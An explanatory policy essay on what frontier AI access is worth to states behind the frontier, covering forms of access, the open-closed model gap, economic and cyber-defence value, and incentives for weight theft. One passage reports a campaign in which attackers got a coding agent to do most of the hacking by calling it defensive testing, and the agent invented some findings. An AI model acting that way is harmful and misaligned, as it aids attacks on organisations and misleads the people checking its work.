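# Why states behind the AI frontier might pay heavily for access, and what that demand means for the spread and theft of frontier models

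## Frontier models, the states behind the frontier, and the forms of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, translate, analyse documents and look for security flaws, whereas older systems did one job each. Companies in the United States and China build these models, and most of the hardware they need is in those two countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, the Chinese share at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Any other government that wants a frontier model's capabilities has to buy access, make do with a published model, try to build its own, or copy or steal one. Which of these it will try, and how much it will pay, depends a good deal on what it would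 get.

### How a model is made and run

A frontier model is a very large network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how training sets these weights. The developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training, with worked examples and rewards for good answers, make the model useful, and the developer ends up with a file containing the final weights.

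Inference is the use of the finished model, in which chips do arithmetic with the weights to turn a question into an answer. Training and inference both need computing power ("compute"), but in very different amounts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the weights plus some similar numbers. At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model's developer recommends 64 or more chips to run it. Serving an entire civil service would take many such sets, since the cost of inference rises with the number of users. Whoever obtains the weights still has to pay for inference but avoids the cost of training, which doesn't depend on the number of users and which only a few companies in the world can pay.

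Developers turn a model's weights into a product by adding filters, search tools and "scaffolding" (software that lets the model plan and act on a computer). Someone who has only the weights must rebuild these additions.

### Near rivals and dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski use "producer states" for the countries that host frontier developers, in practice the United States and China. A lagging state is one whose best independently available AI is behind the frontier. Independently available AI is AI that the state could keep using if every foreign supplier refused to serve it. There are two kinds of lagging states, which want different things.

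A near rival trains advanced models itself and could overtake the leader. China is the one clear case. It is a near rival to the United States, but to a country like Kenya it is a producer state. A dependent state relies on models made elsewhere, and it need not be poor or technically backward. The United Kingdom has strong AI research, but DeepMind, which was founded there, belongs to the American company Alphabet. The country's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws some 25 to 35 times that, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures.

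A dependent state mostly wants a service that works and stays available. Abecassis and colleagues describe its position as a choice between dependency and weakness. If it builds its economy and cyber defences on foreign models, the supplier's government gains leverage over it, but if it holds back, it falls behind the states that did not. A near rival has less use for renting, because its own models are nearly as good and it would be reckless to base military planning on a service that its main competitor can switch off. It gains more from anything that helps it build its own next model sooner. It also cares about its relative position, so it values gaining a month on the leader beyond whatever the model does in that month. The leader can work this out too, so it has less reason to sell.

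Sources differ on whether a dependent state could change category. Woodward and Rogoyski see no country outside the two producers on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Abecassis and colleagues agree that no mid-sized economy can do it alone, but they think a coalition could by pooling chips, data and people. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes emigrants who now work in American laboratories, whom a coalition might try to bring home but does not yet have. If such a coalition formed and succeeded, its members would together become a near rival.

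### Five forms of access

Hosted access, which most customers have, gives the buyer the least control. The model stays on the provider's servers, and the customer sends it tasks over the internet and gets results back. A ministry can build a great deal on this, including agents that write code or search its own networks for flaws. But it cannot keep a copy of the weights or switch off the provider's filters, and its questions pass through a foreign company's machines, where somebody could copy them. The provider can also close the account, and the provider's government can force it to. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide.

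Guaranteed hosted access uses the same servers and connection as ordinary hosted access, but adds a promise of continued service. Woodward and Rogoyski urge dependent states to negotiate for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the service stops. Such terms make a cut-off more damaging to the producer state, financially or diplomatically, but the provider and its government can still impose one.

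The provider could go further and install the model in a data centre on the buyer's soil and operate it there. The buyer's data could then stay in the country. The provider would presumably keep the weights encrypted and hold the keys, so it could still end the service by withdrawing keys, staff or updates, and its government could order it to. The buyer would have some leverage too, because it would have physical control of the machines and could seize them, but a provider worried about theft might refuse the arrangement for that reason. Clear examples are hard to find, and the nearest may be the five-gigawatt AI campus that the United Arab Emirates and the United States have agreed on. Even there, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, the chips, much of the hardware expertise and the legal exposure remain American.

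A developer cannot take back a model's weights once a state has a copy. The state can get them lawfully, by downloading an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to take), or unlawfully, by exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a protected system. Either way, it can run the model in private, adapt it to particular tasks, train away its refusals and give copies to others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible, because the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

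Outsiders still have some influence over anyone who holds a model's weights. Governments that control chip exports can limit how many copies the holder runs. Licences can restrict holders who respect them; Abecassis and colleagues mention that the terms of Meta's open-weight Llama models prohibit most military applications. Because the weights do not improve over time, a holder also needs new ones to keep up with the frontier. A developer that published one generation can decline to publish the next, and a thief has to break in again.

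Knowing how to build the next model gives a state the most control. This know-how, often called algorithmic insights, includes how to choose and clean the data, keep a training run stable for several months, design the rewards, and spot early that an experiment is failing. The weights result from this know-how but reveal very little of it. Money can buy only part of it. Meta had abundant chips and data and still struggled to reach the frontier, which Abecassis and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers. A government cannot remove this knowledge from the people who have it, but it can try to keep them from leaving. It can also withhold hardware, since the know-how cannot produce a model without a training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars.

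A form of access that gives a state more control is not always worth more to that state. A country with no large cluster could not use the secrets of frontier training, so a firm guarantee of hosted access might well be worth more to it. A near rival with its own clusters would value the secrets more than the guarantee.

### How large the gap is

A dependent state with some chips of its own can fall back on an open-weight model if it can't get access to closed ones. The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed models is therefore a fair first measure of what the state would be missing.

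In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the general gap between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and closed models had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government willing to run a Chinese model therefore trails by about three months, while one that is unwilling, or has promised Washington not to, trails by about six.

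The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, then drops, so any quoted figure depends on when in that cycle its author measured it. The gap was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, and the other 29 are the days that had passed since.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag at roughly double Raschka's headline figure. It compares models in October 2026 on an index of cybersecurity ability alone. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the closed models on either side of it: GPT-5.4 from March, with 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, with 162. The leaders in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

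Part of the difference comes from timing. Epoch published on 16 October, nineteen days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the two estimates concern different open models. Most of the difference probably comes from subject matter. In May, Epoch published an analysis that found an average lag of four months on its general index for the period from January 2026. That is much closer to Raschka's figure than to Epoch's result for cybersecurity, although an average over several months is not strictly comparable with a reading on one day.

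Open models are further behind on hacking than on everything else because closed models made an unusual leap there in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded since it began testing in 2023. In July, AISI found that the best open model of the time was only four months behind on short, separate cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. It warned that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps. Six months after those jumps, GLM-5.3 still scored slightly below both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

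The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew on 17 sets of tests and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them. If so, estimates that rely on public tests understate the gap. The published figures also leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

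### The argument in five premises

The case that lagging states will pay heavily for frontier models, and that their demand endangers the security of those models, rests on five claims:

1. The newest frontier models are worth much more to a state than the best AI it can otherwise get. Its willingness to pay, the most it would give for access, is therefore high and may be far above the price that providers charge.
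2. Lawful access to these models is limited, or somebody else can withdraw it.
3. Copying or stealing a model costs less than building one. Copying includes distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities.
4. A state that takes a model can use it, which requires chips, electricity and people who know how to run it.
5. A state that has taken a model can pass it on cheaply to other states or groups, a process known as secondary proliferation.

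If all five hold, demand from lagging states increases the pressure on the companies that guard the weights, because more states have reason to spend more on breaking in. It also makes a capability more likely to spread beyond the first state to obtain it.

The claims depend on one another. If lawful access were plentiful and secure, a government that prized frontier models would buy them, even if theft were cheap. If a thief could not run a stolen model, it could at most sell the file to someone who could. The argument also applies differently to the two kinds of lagging state. A dependent state has the most to fear from losing access but may lack the chips to exploit stolen weights at scale, while a near rival has the chips and the engineers, and the leader is least inclined to sell to it.

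## What access is worth to a state that lacks it

The first premise, that a state would give a great deal for the newest models, depends partly on what else the state could use. Its willingness to pay for frontier access is the benefit it would get with access minus what it would get from its best alternative. A government that already runs a good open-weight model would therefore pay only for the improvement, but one with no chips and no other supplier would pay for everything AI does for it.

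The price of access depends on sellers' costs and on who else is selling. A state that loses access also stops paying for it, so its loss is its willingness to pay minus the extra money it was spending on the frontier model. Economists call this difference consumer surplus, and it can be very large even when the price is low.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a country has a $1 trillion economy, and the yearly benefit of having the newest AI grows by 1 per cent of GDP every year. Both numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. If the country always has the newest models, it gains $10 billion a year from them after one year, $20 billion a year after two, and so on. If it is always three months behind, it gets each increase three months late, so it misses a quarter of a year's growth in the benefit, or $2.5 billion a year. If it is always twelve months behind, it misses $10 billion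 a year. In general, the yearly loss is GDP, times the yearly growth of the benefit as a share of GDP, times the lag in years.

The lags Raschka measured in December 2026 give two more points. The table shows this imaginary country's yearly loss five years after the benefits begin.

| Best alternative | Lag | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model from any country | 93 days | $2.5 billion |
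| Best American open-weight model | 177 days | $4.8 billion |
| A model one year behind | 12 months | $10 billion |
| No AI at all | none to measure | $50 billion |

The figure in the last row is much larger than the others. In the fifth year, a country three months behind still gets $47.5 billion of the $50 billion. On these assumptions, a dependent state should care first about having a decent model it can keep running, and second about having the newest one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for running open-weight or licensed models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Machines on that scale would serve government and critical infrastructure, not a whole economy, but they would cost little compared with any figure in the table.

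Still, $2.5 billion a year is a lot of money. Two years of it would pay for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

The best alternative also depends on who has cut the state off. If one company closes its account, the state can move to another frontier company and lose very little. If a producer state bars all its companies from serving the country, the alternative may be an open-weight model or no model at all. A state might therefore pay billions for access to any frontier model, but almost nothing extra for one company's model over another's.

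The example assumes that benefits grow at a steady rate, so that being behind this year does not make a country fall further behind next year. If a lead compounds, the loss would be larger, a possibility the next section discusses. The example also assumes that a country benefits from a model as soon as it can use it, which is often untrue.

### Who keeps the gain

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that users will keep most of the value AI creates. Older software companies could lock customers in through network effects, as when people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. A company that sends requests to a language model has no such tie and can switch providers by changing a setting. Several laboratories sell models of similar quality, so none can raise its price far without losing business.

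Open-weight models also limit prices, though only loosely. In spring 2026, when Garicano and Saa-Requejo were writing, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. A customer will pay the higher price only if the better answers are worth at least $23.85 more per million tokens. Plenty of customers did pay it, so for some uses the difference in quality was worth more than twenty times the price of the cheaper model.

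When closed providers undercut one another, a lagging state pays less for the same benefit, so it has more to lose from a cut-off. When open-weight models improve, the state's best alternative to the frontier improves, so it is willing to pay less for access and has less to lose. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want Europe and other middle powers to use the second effect deliberately, through a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. The model would serve as insurance, most useful if producer states ration access or a single provider locks in the market.

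They also see ways their argument could fail. A laboratory might learn so much from its customers' use that nobody could catch up, as happened with Google in search, and they think this could happen in coding. Scarce hardware is another complication. AI chips took 9 per cent of the output of TSMC's advanced N3 manufacturing process in 2025, and an industry projection puts their share at 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, TSMC and the chip designer Nvidia ration supply among their customers instead of raising prices until demand falls. Offering to pay more is not enough to get served in a rationed market, so a buyer needs a long contract or a political promise. If frontier models are rationed in the same way, a state could be refused access even when the list price is low.

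Davidson (2026), in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, gives another reason to expect buyers to do well. He points out that AI creates economic value only in combination with things like factories, physical labour, expert know-how, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain should go to the owners of the factories and brands, and so to other countries. Davidson calls this a hope. His essay assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks this would, by default, leave the United States producing perhaps 99 per cent of world output.

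If he is right about the factories, an industrial country such as Germany or Japan would be willing to pay a great deal for access but may still be charged a modest price. A country with unreliable electricity and few engineers has less to combine with AI, so it gains less from access, even if it depends on foreign suppliers just as heavily.

### What falling costs change

The cost of a given level of AI performance falls very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

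The 13-fold figure is an average, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading it as exact. The decline was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some performance levels. The cost also falls fastest at the start, by 66 per cent a quarter when a performance level is new and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

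A state that gets an ability three months late therefore pays about a third of the original price. For routine work, such as translating official forms, that saving may well be worth the wait, but it doesn't help a state that needs an ability now.

Closed models are getting cheaper too, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, so falling prices may not favour open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model in the GPQA example, is a closed OpenAI model. A small new closed model may be the cheapest way to get last year's performance. If so, a state without access to closed models could pay more for a worse model. At the moment, though, open models are usually cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much.

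Lower unit costs have not reduced spending either. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* (2026) illustrates why with a case in which a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to ten cents, but a job that took one unit now takes fifty, so the bill rises from one dollar to five. Uber's chief technology officer said in April 2026 that the company had spent its AI budget for the year in four months, after a coding agent spread among 5,000 engineers. People use AI for more things as it gets cheaper, so falling prices can make an economy more dependent on it.

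### The work that does not need the newest model

The most serious objection to the example is that it treats every improvement at the frontier as useful. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that a lack of intelligence isn't what holds most organisations back. They describe a tax authority that wants to use AI to find fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and pick out odd ones. But the authority must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model helps only a little with that. They also note that the United States spent $27 billion on a programme to digitise hospital records, starting in 2009. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on those records.

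Company data from 2026 fit this picture fairly well. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports McKinsey's yearly survey of organisations around the world. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and 44 per cent said it was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Only about 6 per cent called the impact significant and credited AI with at least 5 per cent of profit. Models had improved enormously since the previous survey, so if new models quickly led to profit, one would expect the 37 per cent share to have risen.

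This is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit doesn't show whether the effect grew at those companies. Profit is also a poor measure of what a country gains. If every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition can force them all to pass the savings on to customers, which makes the country richer without raising the firms' profits. Eight in ten respondents did say that AI had made them personally more productive. The survey supports the view that organisations adapt slowly, but it can't show that the newest models are worth little to those that have adapted.

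Comparisons between open and closed models show more directly what access is worth. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid growth. Mozilla found that both open and closed models were adequate for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Closed models' advantage was in tasks of roughly eight to twelve hours, which Mozilla expected open models to manage about four months later.

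So the example probably overstates the economic loss from a short lag. If only a tenth of the yearly growth in benefit required the newest model, being three months behind would cost $250 million a year instead of $2.5 billion. A state could well pay that much for access, but it would be unlikely to reorganise its foreign policy to get it. The benefits that do need the newest model come mostly from long, difficult technical work, including finding security vulnerabilities in computer systems.

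### Frontier access as part of cyber defence

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. Capable models make attacks cheaper, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. A producer state can cut off a dependent state's defenders by administrative order, but attackers can still download open-weight models, trick closed ones or use ordinary commercial accounts. The dependent state may then have to defend itself with worse tools than its attackers have.

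Their first evidence on attack is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations by presenting the work to it as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some of its findings, so people had to check them.

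Tests also show that models are getting better at attacking networks. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. Each full attempt cost about £65. By July, the strongest closed models could finish a 32-step simulated attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, while the open-weight Kimi K3 finished it in one out of ten. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3's successor performed about as well as a closed model from June.

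That result means a dependent state's fallback is now a capable cyber model, but every attacker can download the same one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a trailing capability as a floor rather than parity, because an attacker with a newer model would still have the advantage.

Woodward and Rogoyski's best defensive example is Big Sleep, a Google agent that looks for software flaws. In July 2025 it found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that until then only attackers had known about. The developers could fix it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that made extensive use of security AI and automation saved more than $2 million per breach. But the study dates from 2024 and covers security automation of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of the value of a frontier model.

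They also say that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software, default passwords and services exposed to the internet by accident. For a poor state, they think, a pound spent on fixing these almost certainly buys more protection than a pound spent on training a model. Buying access, however, costs far less than training. Models can also help with the basics by sorting alerts, reviewing code or deciding which patches are urgent, though Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much of this work doesn't need a frontier model. The newest model is worth most for finding unknown flaws before an attacker does.

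A government gains little from finding more software vulnerabilities if it can't patch the ones it already knows about. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to them.

Some of the benefit also reaches states that have no access. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives its Mythos model to large technology companies, security firms and maintainers of critical software. When they repair a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer. But outside companies are unlikely to repair the custom software behind a country's tax office or hospitals, so for that the state needs its own model or a supplier that will lend it one. Chatham House's *In the face of growing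 AI cyber threats* (2026) treats who gets these models as a central question for middle powers. Similarly, NCSC's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), April guidance from New Zealand's cyber agency, warns that attackers can exploit newly found flaws at greater speed and scale, and advises defenders to look for ways to use AI too.

Nobody has a good estimate of what this protection is worth in money, but suppose that frontier access lowers the yearly chance of a $20 billion cyber disaster from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. The expected saving is then $200 million a year. Most governments would pay more than that, just as homeowners pay more for insurance than their expected losses, because they fear the disaster more than they mind the premium. The fear is reasonable, given that Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government's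 systems with ransomware. Woodward and Rogoyski add that companies in a cut-off state lose productivity as well as their defences.

### Paying because a rival already has it

The benefits described so far depend mainly on a state's own models, but security benefits also depend on the models others have. Positional value is the part of a state's willingness to pay that comes from its standing relative to others.

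Suppose two hostile neighbours would each pay $1 billion a year for frontier access if the other had none. Once one of them buys it, the other faces a stronger opponent and might pay $2 billion, half of it to undo the disadvantage. If both buy, their relative position is the same as before, but both are now paying the sellers. Selling access to one state can therefore raise what its rival will pay, which isn't true of most goods. A dependent state with a dangerous neighbour may pay for access that its economy hardly needs.

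Between a leader and a near rival, the same logic can make a sale impossible. Suppose that access would give the rival a military advantage worth $3 billion a year, and that the leader would lose exactly as much, because the advantage is relative. The leader would be worse off selling for less than $3 billion, and the rival would be worse off paying more. If access also brought the rival $1 billion in ordinary economic gains, both could benefit from a price between $3 billion and $4 billion. The company that owns the model, unlike its government, gets the revenue and doesn't bear the military loss, so it might sell at the list price if the law allowed. A rival may therefore be willing to pay a lot but make no lawful purchase, and it then has reason to look at other ways of getting the model, including theft.

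A state that hosts the developers gets advantages that no customer can buy. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and worked with it on what to reveal and when. On 2 December, the government publicly referred to the discoveries and called for a faster move to newer encryption standards, which don't have these weaknesses.

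The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. But early notice lets a government start protecting its own systems before other countries know about the weaknesses. It could also, in principle, let an intelligence service exploit a weakness while foreign systems still have it. A foreign government with the best commercial subscription would have had neither opportunity, because the models that found the weaknesses were not for sale.

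## Whether being a few months behind matters

In the trillion-dollar example, a country three months behind stays three months behind, so its yearly loss never grows. If a short lag turned into a long one, early access would be worth far more. The lag could grow across a whole economy if being richer made a country grow faster, or in AI research alone if better models helped their owners build the next ones sooner.

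### Growth that depends on size

Davidson makes the economic case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every thirty years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of physical as well as mental work, could change this. A country today cannot manufacture workers. With AGI it could, by building chips and robots. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more chips and robots, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. His equation for this is:

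Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output t years later, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size affects growth. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose one economy starts at $2 trillion and another at $1 trillion, and k is 0.02 per trillion dollars per year. At first the larger one grows at 4 per cent a year and the smaller at 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but any others would give the same pattern.

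| Years from start | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 2 |
| 10 | $3.3 trillion | $1.25 trillion | 2.7 |
| 20 | $10 trillion | $1.7 trillion | 6 |
| 24 | $50 trillion | $1.9 trillion | 26 |

In year 25 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before a physical limit stops the acceleration. Davidson expects the leader to reach the limits of technology eventually. The others would then catch up, unless the leader had used its head start to seize something lasting, such as most of the solar energy in space. For one country to pull so far ahead before then, output would have to double every couple of years. He thinks it could one day double in weeks, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

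The smaller economy in the table falls behind because it started at half the size, which is a worse problem than getting new models three months late. If two economies follow exactly the same path under Davidson's equation, one three months behind the other, the leader's advantage as a share of the follower's output is the lag in years times the leader's current growth rate. The leader is 0.75 per cent larger when it is growing at 3 per cent a year, 10 per cent larger at 40 per cent, and twice the size at an annual rate of 400 per cent. A few months therefore make little difference to a country's relative wealth at the growth rates of the past century, but would make a large difference at the rates Davidson thinks possible.

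### Trade, supply chains and copying

Davidson considers the objection that countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they all traded together. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest combined. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and he reckons that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

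No country makes everything it needs, however. Without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterward, and at very high growth rates it would soon recover. The leader could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

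Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. The country at the frontier has to discover new technology, while others can adopt it, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made models like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of how its performance rose with the computing power used to answer.

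A government that wanted to stop its technology from spreading abroad would have to forbid many sales that make its own country richer, keep out spies and hackers, and prevent foreigners from buying even one robot to take apart. American companies compete for foreign customers, and most of the world's factories are abroad, so Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread by default. He concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block that spread. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

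A leader that blocks the spread of its technology therefore gives lagging states more reason to steal frontier models. If the technology spreads, those states can catch up cheaply and have little reason to pay or steal to avoid a short lag. If the leader blocks it, they have much more to fear from falling behind and fewer lawful ways to catch up.

### A permanent two-month lag

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Leicht applies a similar worry to the 193 countries that have no frontier developer. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the initial list included no company or government outside the United States. By late May, Leicht writes, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. A later executive order gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before public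 release. Leicht thinks it reasonable to expect at least similar delays for future models, and that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound once models can do more valuable work, such as finding the easiest discoveries in a field or improving a production line.

He argues partly that in some kinds of competition, such as hacking, financial trading or selling services at scale, no model is good enough if the opponent's is better. He also expects companies that follow close behind the frontier to struggle as they have to spend more and more on chips, and he saw Chinese developers giving up on open releases. At least one has not given up on them, as it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

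Leicht thinks the economies of countries left behind would keep growing at roughly the pace seen since the Industrial Revolution, while the leaders' economies grew much faster. He compares the slower-growing countries to an eighteenth-century society that kept improving its sailing ships until it met a steel-hulled steamship.

A two-month lag alone would not produce that outcome. A navy that adopted steam two months late would have been fine. Leicht's periphery consists mainly of countries that react to the lag by shutting out American AI and protecting their own, so their firms use worse tools for years and need ever more protection. A short lag in access compounds only if something makes the early gains permanent. For example, firms with early access might patent the easiest discoveries or win customers who then stay. That could well happen in some industries, but Leicht gives no measurements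 of it. He also openly assumes that AI will transform the economy and that American developers will reap most of the gains.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The case for compounding is stronger inside the companies that build the models. A laboratory's research multiplier is the number of months of ordinary progress it makes in one month with AI's help. If a leader is three months ahead of a follower, and its newest models have just given it a multiplier of 1.7, it makes 20.4 months of ordinary progress over the next year. How far behind the follower ends up depends on how much AI speeds up its own research once its models are as good as those the leader had at the start.

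| Follower's multiplier | Gap after one year, in months of ordinary progress | Time the follower needs to cover that gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 11.4 months |
| 1.3, starting after three months | 8.7 | 6.7 months |
| 1.7, starting after three months | 5.1 | 3 months |

In the bottom row, the follower is still exactly three months behind on the calendar, but those three months now contain about five months of ordinary progress. The calendar lag grows only if the follower gets less out of equally good models, perhaps because it has fewer chips for experiments. The lag may shrink if the follower can learn the leader's results without repeating all the failed experiments behind them.

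Each month of lead becomes more valuable as the multiplier on the pace of progress rises. At a multiplier of 4, a three-month lead equals a year of ordinary progress, and at 10 it equals two and a half years. The leader could then have abilities that the follower has not planned for, and a few months might be enough time to use them.

### The evidence from 2026

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, produced the most detailed evidence for a multiplier well above one. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.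 It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's own version of a general capabilities index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR did not determine which explains the difference.

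Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions weaken the public case for the estimate, but they also suggest Anthropic thinks a rival could use the redacted information to catch up.

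The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply in response. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its forecasts had barely moved. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of that happening by then had been less than 4 per cent. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI systems will be good enough at research that a company would choose them over the best human researchers working without AI. They relied on METR's assessment more than on any other source, so their forecast adds little independent support for the 1.7 estimate.

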